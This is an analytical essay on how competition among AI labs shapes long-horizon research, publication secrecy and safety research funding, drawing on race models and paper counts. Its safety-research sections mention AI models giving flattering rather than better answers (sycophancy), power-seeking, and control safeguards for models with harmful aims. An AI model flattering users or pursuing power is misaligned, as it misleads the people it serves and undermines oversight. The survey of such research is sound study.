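Much of the effort that OpenAI, Google and Meta moved to their main models went into coding and agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. At first coding looked like a market of programmers, but by 2026 the same technology supported products for everyone else. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, is built on its coding tool and organises files or drafts documents. A lab that fell behind in coding therefore risked losing office customers too, as Google found.

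Coding also matters to the labs because AI researchers spend much of their time writing programs and running experiments, so a model that does this well can help build its successor. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without people directing each step. In a June 2026 paper, Anthropic said its work was heading in this direction and that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic supported a pause in development, but only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

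The business plan in Anthropic's prospectus includes the same idea. Mowshowitz calls the idea "closing the loop" and considers it the core of the plan. The prospectus's warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals is weak evidence by itself, because lawyers fill prospectuses with warnings to protect the company. Anthropic's spending commitments are better evidence. By Mowshowitz's count, it has committed to about $800 billion of compute, roughly six times its cash on hand. It can pay only if its revenue keeps growing very quickly or investors provide more money, and either would be difficult if its models fell behind.

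The other labs are making similar bets. OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher, and in July 2026 Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. At Google, Brin had pushed resources towards recursive self-improvement, among other areas.

Even the people who left Google in August chose to work on this problem. Dean, Vinyals and two other senior Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Dean described its mission as "to automate machine learning, science, and engineering" (Jacobs and Dean). The company plans to build systems that repeatedly propose an experiment, run it and learn from the result, with thousands of experiments running at once. According to *Discovery Loop*, a page by Radical Ventures,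 one of its investors, the company will start with machine-learning research, applying its systems first to their own development, and later move to the physical world. Google is also an investor and will supply computing services.

Dean and his colleagues left to pursue a goal that Google's co-founder was already promoting inside the company, which makes it harder to attribute the August departures to commercial pressure. The researchers may also have wanted shares in a new company or more freedom to choose their own methods. Axios found similar motives among researchers who change jobs, and also found that they wanted computing power.

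Like long-horizon research, automating research could take years and might fail, but it has three advantages that most long-horizon research lacks. A lab can use an automated researcher internally and keep most of the benefit. Managers can measure progress, for instance by the length of the programming tasks that a model completes, much as drug companies could use blood counts in trials for blood cancers. And the lab can sell every improvement in coding immediately. Race pressure can therefore increase spending on a distant goal if the first steps towards it are profitable.

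The theory of crowded research problems applies directly to automated AI research. At least four organisations are working on it, mostly in secret, and they are probably repeating many of one another's experiments. Some duplication is worthwhile when the prize is this large, but the theory predicts more than would be best.

Expecting automated research can also make other long-term work look like a waste of time. Suppose a problem would take a team five years, and in two years the lab will have an automated researcher that works five times as fast. If the team starts now, it can do two years of the work and leave the remaining three years' worth to the automated researcher, which needs 0.6 years, so the project finishes after 2.6 years. If the lab waits, the automated researcher does all the work in one year, and the project finishes after three. By starting now, the lab pays for two years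 of salaries and chips to get the answer less than five months sooner.

A lab with no rivals could reason the same way, so some of the decline in long-horizon research may come from optimism about AI rather than from competition. The reasoning depends heavily on when the automated researcher arrives. If it takes ten years, the team that waited will finish in year 11, six years later than it could have finished without it.

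If automated researchers work, they could make neglected questions much cheaper to study, but they would not remove the conflict over chips. A lab with a thousand promising experiments and enough compute for a hundred would still have to choose, and it may choose even more of the ones that improve the next model. With research labour plentiful, the rules for sharing out compute would matter more than they do now.

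### Long-horizon work that continued

The three labs kept some of their long-term goals. Biology has probably kept the strongest position at Alphabet, because it has its own company, Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs. Developing a drug takes many years. Hassabis, who called health the most important application of AI, said in August that he would give Isomorphic more of his attention. This change resulted from the same reorganisation that worried researchers at DeepMind.

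DeepMind lost some of its best-known protein researchers. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic in 2026, as did his colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. Nolan's sources mentioned aggressive recruitment by rivals and frustration at being behind. Frequent departures can interrupt a research programme even if no executive cuts it because, as Axios pointed out, such programmes depend on teams that work together for long periods. Anthropic may have gained a biology programme, although researchers who change labs do not always keep the same subject.

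Robotics continues in some form at all three companies, mostly in connection with their main models. Pichai cited the latest version of Gemini Robotics as an example of Google's breakthroughs, and OpenAI said that its Sora researchers would keep studying world simulation for robots. *Reimagining Independence*, a Meta company post from July 2026, describes how the University of Pittsburgh uses Meta's vision models to develop robots that assist people. The post is better evidence of what Meta's researchers finished in earlier years than of what they are starting now.

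Mathematics shows how specialised research can become part of work on a lab's main model. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad's problems with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems designed for mathematics. The next year it reached gold-medal standard with a version of Gemini, its general model. Someone who looked only for a separate mathematics budget might wrongly conclude that Google had lost interest in the subject, even though its results had improved. Computers can often check the answers to mathematical problems, which makes the problems good training material for a general model and gives a lab a commercial reason to continue the work.

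Long-horizon subjects therefore did fairly well when the main model could help with them or when a separate company worked on them. Alternatives to the main model did much worse. Tworek, who wanted OpenAI to try a different way for models to learn, and LeCun, who thought language models would not reach human-level intelligence, both left their labs. Hassabis may also have favored an alternative. Dan Shipper, who runs a software company, told his followers in August that Hassabis considered world models, which predict how a physical environment will change, more important in the long run than the coding that Google needed to compete. But Shipper was commenting from outside Google, and the company continues to work on world models.

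Executives had scientific reasons for rejecting these alternatives, and the rapid progress of language models since then has mostly supported those reasons. But several labs made the same choice at about the same time. If language models stop improving before they can automate research, all of these labs will need a different approach at once, and the people who have spent years developing alternatives will be working somewhere else.

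## What AI labs stopped publishing

When a leading lab stops publishing on a subject, it may have ended the work or only stopped describing it, because these labs have become more secretive since 2023. Companies in general were also publishing less science long before the AI race, which makes the cause of any decline harder to establish.

### How a race holds papers back

A published method saves rivals the time they would have needed to find it themselves. Suppose a lab discovers a better way to train models. Its rivals would need 12 months to discover it on their own, but could copy it from a paper in two. The lab would stay ahead for two months if it published at once, or eight if it waited six months. If rivals needed only six months to discover the method, the same delay would preserve the lab's whole lead, because they would already have the method when the paper came out.

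A lab without close rivals loses little by publishing, and it gains a reputation, recruits and useful criticism. Under race pressure, it loses more by publishing without gaining more in return. The best-known example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes Google DeepMind's newer publishing rules as an attempt to keep rivals such as OpenAI from benefiting from its latest work.

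Deciding whether each paper is safe to release takes time from both its authors and the senior researchers who review it. The authors also risk losing credit while they wait. If there is a 5% chance each month that another group will publish the same result, a six-month delay gives the authors a 26% chance of being second.

Limits on publishing affect which projects researchers choose, and could either encourage or discourage long-horizon research. Researchers who want to publish have a reason to work on subjects far from the main model, where the lab's reviewers are less likely to object. But managers have less reason to fund that work, because a company gains less from taking part in a research community once other labs stop contributing. Papers are also among the few early results a long-horizon project can produce, so without them managers are more likely to judge the project by what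 it does for the next model.

### Technical reports since GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data preparation and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition, because OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, when models could do more harm.

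Sutskever's answer is unusually direct evidence of race pressure, since citing safety would have made OpenAI look better. But it explains only why OpenAI kept the details secret, not how it chose what to research, because OpenAI had already done the research and was about to sell the result.

Other labs now withhold the same kinds of detail. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest models. Of 2025's 95 notable models, developers released 80 without training code and only four with open-source training code. In 2020, about as many models came with open-source training code as came with none. The largest reported model size has stayed near one trillion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) for three years because the frontier labs stopped reporting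 the sizes of their models. The reported figures therefore make it look as if models stopped growing, although estimates of their training compute kept rising.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including the data and compute behind them and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and the set of companies in 2025, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but they also found companies withholding facts they had disclosed before. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025.

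IBM, which is not racing to build the most capable model, scored 95. Its score could reflect the absence of race pressure, but it could also reflect its customers, because IBM and the other high scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may insist on knowing what they are buying. Midjourney, which makes an image generator and is not a frontier lab, scored 14, the same as xAI, so companies outside the frontier race can be as secretive as those in it.

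### Google DeepMind's review rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also tightened its rules for scientific papers. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the newspaper's report to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the changes were meant to protect the company's edge in AI.

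According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Hiding Gemini's weaknesses protects its sales. Google's reason for hiding OpenAI's weaknesses is less obvious, but DeepMind may have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing Gemini's.

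DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. An embargo is compatible with that commitment, because a delayed paper still comes out. Judging how much the rules matter would require knowing how many papers DeepMind delayed and how many it blocked entirely.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. But the reported embargo applied to generative AI, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not help a rival build a better chatbot. A more likely reason to keep such a system secret would be Alphabet's drug company, Isomorphic Labs.

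The rules may also have made it harder for DeepMind to keep researchers. Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers told Nolan that the tighter publication rules may have weakened the lab's appeal. However, 39% of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also withhold basic facts about their models, so freedom to publish is unlikely to have been the main attraction.

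### OpenAI's economic research

Tom Cunningham's complaint about OpenAI concerned its treatment of unwelcome findings rather than valuable methods. He left the economic research team in September 2025 and described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relays a Wired report. At least one other member of the team had also left. Anonymous sources told Wired that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing evidence of job losses and preferred positive results, such as an estimate that AI saves its users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

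The team's position in the company could encourage this. Aaron Chatterji, the chief economist, reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a former political adviser known for handling scandals, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. An executive who looks after a company's reputation has a reason to prefer good news, but that does not prove that Lehane blocked any particular paper.

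OpenAI denied suppressing research, and a spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was not only a research institution and had to "take agency for the outcomes" of the technology it releases. Cunningham and the spokesperson could both be right, since a team can grow and still find it harder to publish bad news.

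Race pressure explains this case poorly. Publishing a finding that AI eliminates jobs would not give Google a method it could use, and the finding could embarrass every lab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much office work, so being in the race does not force a company to avoid the subject.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives on whether the company and the world were ready for much more capable AI, left in October 2024, partly because he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that this was because so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable. His other reasons for leaving included a wish to be less biased.

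In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited outside economists to propose studies, offering them $25,000, another $7,500 a month for an assistant, and data on how people use its products. The suggested topics include which workers AI displaces and who is not benefiting from it. The economists design and analyse their studies independently, but they have to coordinate publication through OpenAI's review process. The programme could produce unwelcome findings, but its projects last between two and 12 months, so it is unlikely to support much long-horizon research.

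### What counts of papers show

Two studies have measured companies' presence at the major AI conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify which of 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024 had an author who worked for a company. The model was right about 96% of the time in a hand-checked sample of 160 papers. The share of papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell.

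Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies were publishing fewer papers, but a falling share does not establish this. The five conferences published 5,921 papers in 2020 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of company papers could have fallen only if their share had dropped by more than half.

The same study found a similar pattern in theoretical papers by all authors. Their number grew roughly sixfold between 2014 and 2024, from about 120 to about 720, but their share fell from 10% to 6% because experimental work grew faster.

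*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looked at funders instead of employers, using the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers with company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are lower bounds, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder. Researchers also have little reason to list their own employer as a funder, so the method probably captures companies' support for universities better than the labs' own research.

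Both shares peaked before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the race that followed cannot have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Gnewuch and Ruas mention two other possible causes. The pandemic accustomed researchers to posting papers online without waiting for a conference, and economic pressures led companies to cut costs.

Preprints, which are papers that researchers share before peer review, show a different pattern. The Prompt Index's *The ChatGPT Effect on AI Research Networks* summarises a study of the AI section of a large preprint website.

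| Authors' employers | Papers in 2021 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 5,241 | 18,335 |
| Companies only | 729 | 2,594 |
| Both | 2,528 | 7,441 |
| Unknown | 4,021 | 16,462 |

The number of papers with at least one known company author tripled, from 3,257 to 10,035. Their share of the papers whose authors' employers were known fell from 38% to 35%. The study left more than a third of the 2025 papers unclassified, so the fall in share may not be real, but the growth in numbers is hard to doubt.

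Most of these companies are not frontier labs, so the totals could hide a sharp fall at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compares individual companies and finds that Google and Microsoft led in both papers and citations between 2010 and 2023. No comparable public count by lab seems to run through 2026, although Strauss and co-authors found a fall in published AI papers.

### Why fewer papers need not mean less research

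OpenAI had the fewest papers of the 23 companies in the 2023 comparison, yet it built GPT-3 and GPT-4 during those years. Conference counts miss work that a lab keeps secret or describes only in a blog post or a report about a new model. For example, they leave out OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model, because neither appeared at a conference.

The papers companies submit to conferences may also be unrepresentative of their research. Since 2018, company papers have tended to document code, data and experiments more fully than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now submit mainly academic-style research, whose code and data no longer give them a competitive advantage. If so, a count of papers could overstate the amount of long-horizon research.

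Suppose a lab has 60 projects on its main model and 40 long-horizon projects, and publishes one paper from each. A few years later it has 150 main-model projects and 30 long-horizon ones, but it now publishes papers from only a fifth of the main-model projects and still publishes one from every long-horizon project, so it produces 30 papers of each kind. Long-horizon research has risen from 40% to 50% of the lab's papers, while falling from 40% to 17% of its projects.

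Papers also appear months or years after a lab has decided what to work on, so staff records can show a change sooner. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors during the previous year. Some moved to Gemini-related projects, which looks like a shift towards the main model. Others moved to enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, which are also long-term research subjects.

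Zeki found that specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of the people leaving DeepMind over the past year but only 15.6% of those joining, and called this a net loss. But whether DeepMind lost specialists overall depends on how many people joined and left. If two people joined for each one who left, every 100 leavers would include about 19 of these specialists and the 200 people joining would include about 31, so DeepMind would have gained specialists even as they became a smaller share of its staff. Zeki also found that the lab was gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science, which does not fit the idea that Gemini, its main model, is crowding out everything else.

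A published paper is good evidence that a lab did the research. But a lab can also do research without publishing it, so a missing paper is weak evidence that the lab didn't do the work, unless it has also moved staff or compute to other work.

### Whether labs hold back safety papers less

Labs have less commercial reason to hide safety research that would not help a rival build a better model. Interpretability is an example, although some of its methods could improve a model. A lab may want its rivals to adopt its safety methods, because an accident at one company could lead to new restrictions on all of them.

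Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to hide much more about training data and compute than about how they tested their models for risks. But the companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. A customer might learn that a model had passed, but other safety researchers would have trouble checking the result or improving the test.

Labs may be more reluctant to publish safety research that makes their own products look bad. According to the Financial Times, work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products was among the hardest to publish under DeepMind's new rules. Such work could include safety research, such as a study showing that Gemini gives dangerous advice. Fortune (2024) recalled that Sam Altman had berated Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Because Toner was a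 director, the incident is better evidence of Altman's attitude to criticism than of the rules for OpenAI's researchers.

Brundage thought that policy work is better done outside a company more often than safety and security work is. That fits the idea that publication limits affect technical safety research less than policy work, but he was also considering bias and influence.

A lab could settle much of this by disclosing how many papers on each subject its reviewers approved, delayed and rejected. Until then, published papers could mislead readers in two ways. If labs hide methods for improving their models more often than safety methods, safety will make up a larger share of their papers than of their research. And if they hide embarrassing results, the safety papers they publish will make their models look safer than they are.

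## Which safety research a race squeezes and which it pays for

A lab in a hurry can take fewer precautions with the model it is about to release, or it can do less research on how to make models safe. The best-known theory of AI races is about precautions. The effect on research is harder to predict, because a lab that wants to win has good reason to fund safety research that also improves its products.

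### Why the leader takes risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for every team.

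Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − d. Winning that way is worth s − d to the follower, because its AI would succeed with that probability. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

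s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

So the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is d/e, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, that level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the leader chose 0.8 in the second case, the follower could win with a safety level of about 0.5. Winning that way would be worth about 0.5 to the follower, more than the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win.

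The leader wins in both cases. All of the danger comes from the precautions it gives up to stop the follower from overtaking it.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking and disasters are less likely. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from their formulas.

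| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in every column, with an exception at higher values of μ when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

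Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information about teams' capabilities also increases the danger. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has to choose its precautions for an average race, but if it can see a rival just behind it, it has to give up nearly all of them. This is bad news for frontier labs, because they test one another's models as soon as they come out and several labs appear to be roughly level.

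But the teams in this model choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, they can hold back without government enforcement, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

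In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an informal truce. Frontier labs release models every few months and watch one another closely, so their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's repeated decisions than to a single choice. Knowing less about one another therefore seems unlikely to make labs safer.

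### Rivals that are behind

In Armstrong's model, the leader is safest when it is far ahead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the governance researchers Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states racing to use a dangerous technology and find that this is not always true. If the states are bitter enemies, a fairly capable trailing state will gamble on an unsafe version to get ahead. In that case, the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up. The trailing state waits if it is far behind or if the two states are only moderately hostile.

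They also found that safety improvements can backfire. If rivals are avoiding the most dangerous version of a technology, making that version safer may persuade them to use it, which can cancel the benefit or increase the total risk. Likewise, a lab that developed a better way to contain a dangerous model might build one it would otherwise have avoided.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice also raised a player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

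The main predictions failed. Players made unsafe choices about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns among the 338 players. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. They also seemed to make fewer unsafe choices when they were ahead, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two most complete analyses.

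These patterns need a new test, because the researchers looked for them only after their original predictions had failed. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment does not show how people would treat the risk of a disaster that harms everyone.

### Research can make precautions cheaper

In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety slows a team by a fixed amount. Safety research can reduce that amount. Suppose both teams learn a method that halves it. The follower now has to cut its safety level twice as far to catch up, so the leader can double its own safety level to 2d/e, where d is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%, the same drop that halving enmity would produce. If precautions didn't slow teams at all, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

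*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up development, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. The rapid growth of frontier labs' compute could therefore be good or bad for safety. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them could let them pursue both safety and new capabilities.

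With enough firms in the race, each one continues even though it expects the result to be worse than if nobody succeeded. Dziuda's explanation is that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. If she is right, a lab's executives can sincerely believe that safety research is badly underfunded and still use the next chip to speed up development.

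Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats safety research as a stock of knowledge that keeps protecting later models. In the paper's scenario, which is illustrative rather than an estimate, a race among three labs has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, five times the usual amount in the model, the chance would fall to about 54%. If they all had to slow down to the pace that would be best for them jointly, it would fall to about 4%.

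Gan's result depends heavily on his assumption that extra compute helps safety research only modestly. In his model, five times the compute makes safety knowledge grow about 1.6 times as fast, whereas slowing down gives researchers years of extra time. If a shortage of chips is the main limit on safety research, as some at OpenAI said it was for other kinds of research, a larger share of compute would help more than he estimates. The labs in his model also can't choose how much to spend on safety, so the model doesn't show how a race would change their safety budgets.

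### Safety research that sells

The best example of safety research that a race rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Before this training, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Afterwards it is more likely to do what the user asked. The same training also makes it less likely to insult people or explain how to commit a crime.

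Few customers would pay for a chatbot that ignored their requests, and a technique for making chatbots follow requests becomes more valuable to a lab when it falls behind a rival. In the worked example of quick and long projects, the technique is a quick project that also improves safety.

The same commercial pressure favours some kinds of research on human feedback over others. People can only give useful feedback on answers they can judge, and judging gets harder as models do more difficult work. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of a model argue against each other and a person decides which is right. Another trains a more capable model to imitate a person working with many AI assistants, then repeats the process.

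In 2024 Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that were nearly ready to use, because these would benefit them sooner and more reliably than methods that needed years more research. If they were right, labs will fund work on human feedback generously for the models they are selling now, but much less for models that people can't supervise, where a failure of human feedback would be most dangerous.

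Customers' preferences can also differ from what is safe. Research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that models tend to give agreeable, well-written answers instead of better ones, probably because human raters like such answers. A lab that trained its model to please users could gain customers and make the model less honest.

Competition among the companies that build products on a lab's model can also lead them to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that pays for extra training to prevent such mistakes lowers its costs and can take business from the others. In Tsoy's model, competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would be best for their combined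 profits.

The company that supplies the underlying model may spend too little on safety, because it has to bargain with each agency and receives only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Nelson and Arrow saw the same problem in basic research. Tsoy's main economic model has only one supplier, so it does not show what happens when several labs race. Tsoy also deliberately leaves out catastrophes and covers only the more ordinary faults that extra training data can reduce.

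When a travel agency's chatbot makes a mistake, the agency can easily tell and soon suffers the consequences. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are spread over many people, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without her consent, the victim may never have been the AI company's customer. A race makes this worse when prevention takes time, because a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

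### Which topics had few papers

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into nine topics and added two topics for which they had found no papers. They also considered whether each kind of research would make a company's products more useful, improve its reputation or help it comply with regulations. The last column of the table summarises their views on usefulness.

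| Topic | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Yes, greatly |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirectly, by helping researchers design better models |
| Robustness, or reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Yes, in work where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations, or tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Somewhat, through lessons about improving models |
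| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | No, and it might limit what models can do |
| Honest AI | 3 | Yes, greatly |
| Safety by design, or new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | Unlikely in the near future |
| Unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little |
| Model organisms, or simple models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety, or risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Yes, as companies deploy more agents |
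| Control, or safeguards that work even if a model has harmful aims | 0 | Little, except by allowing wider use |

Commercial usefulness explains the top and much of the bottom of the table, but not all of it. Making models more honest would be very valuable commercially, yet it had only three papers. Labs may have kept some of that research secret because it was valuable. Interpretability had 19 papers, although its commercial benefits were indirect. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may be the reason. The commitments of founders and researchers can therefore sustain research that has little commercial reward.

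Companies would probably neglect some safety research even without a race. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model to study it may alarm the public and give regulators a reason to act. If its products later cause harm, a court could use the research as evidence that the company knew about the danger. When several companies' agents cause an accident together, it may be hard to say who was responsible, so no single company has much reason to prevent such accidents. A monopoly would also face the public, regulatory and legal risks of studying deceptive models, but it would not share responsibility for accidents with other companies.

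Companies also have mixed motives for the safety research they do fund. They need evaluations to reassure customers and regulators, but a lab that designs its own tests has a reason to make them easy to pass. A race strengthens that reason, because a failed test could delay a release. More papers on evaluations would therefore not necessarily mean better protection.

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain unattractive to companies. Safety by design is the clearest example of long-horizon safety research. It includes attempts to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within certain limits, and theoretical work on what it means for a system to have goals. Such research would be slow, and the first systems it produced might well be less capable than existing models, in which case a lab could not use them without falling behind.

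They expected companies to do more research on honesty, unlearning, power-seeking and control. Control was a very new subject, and they didn't think it particularly conflicted with companies' interests. One reader objected that companies also had little incentive to study control. But a lab that wants to deploy an agent it does not fully trust needs safeguards right away, so control research could become commercially valuable as agents become more capable.

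### How much the search missed

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, pointed out in *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post about the study, that counting papers is a crude way to measure research. A count gives a major discovery and a minor result equal weight. Delaney and colleagues had already corrected one version of their study because faulty code had excluded relevant papers.

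In the comments on the post, Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated that the study had missed about half of the lab's papers on the subject. He listed three missing papers, two blog posts of similar quality to work that the study had counted for Anthropic, and two more papers that would qualify under a broad definition. Delaney replied that the search had covered only papers that had certain words in their titles or were linked on the companies' websites. He did not want to add papers by hand for one company, because that would make the comparison inconsistent.

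Adding all seven would raise interpretability from 24% of the papers to 30%, still second to human feedback at 36%, so Conmy's criticism hardly changes the ranking of the largest topics. It matters more for comparisons between labs, since the study counted Anthropic's short research updates only because Anthropic's website called them papers.

The counts for the smallest topics are also uncertain, because a few missing papers could multiply them. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interactions between agents, and it had developed a set of tests of whether AI agents cooperate, but the count included none of this work. The zero for multi-agent safety is therefore too low, though the topic would need dozens more papers to match human feedback.

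### Before and after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of safety that includes how AI products affect people after release. It identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers, with the help of a language model, among 9,439 generative AI papers published from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (the three that Delaney studied, plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. The study divided credit for joint papers among institutions in proportion to how many of the authors each had.

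Safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. If competition were crowding out safety research in general, one might expect the companies' share to be lower than the universities'. But labs' secrecy about how they improve their models probably inflates the companies' share.

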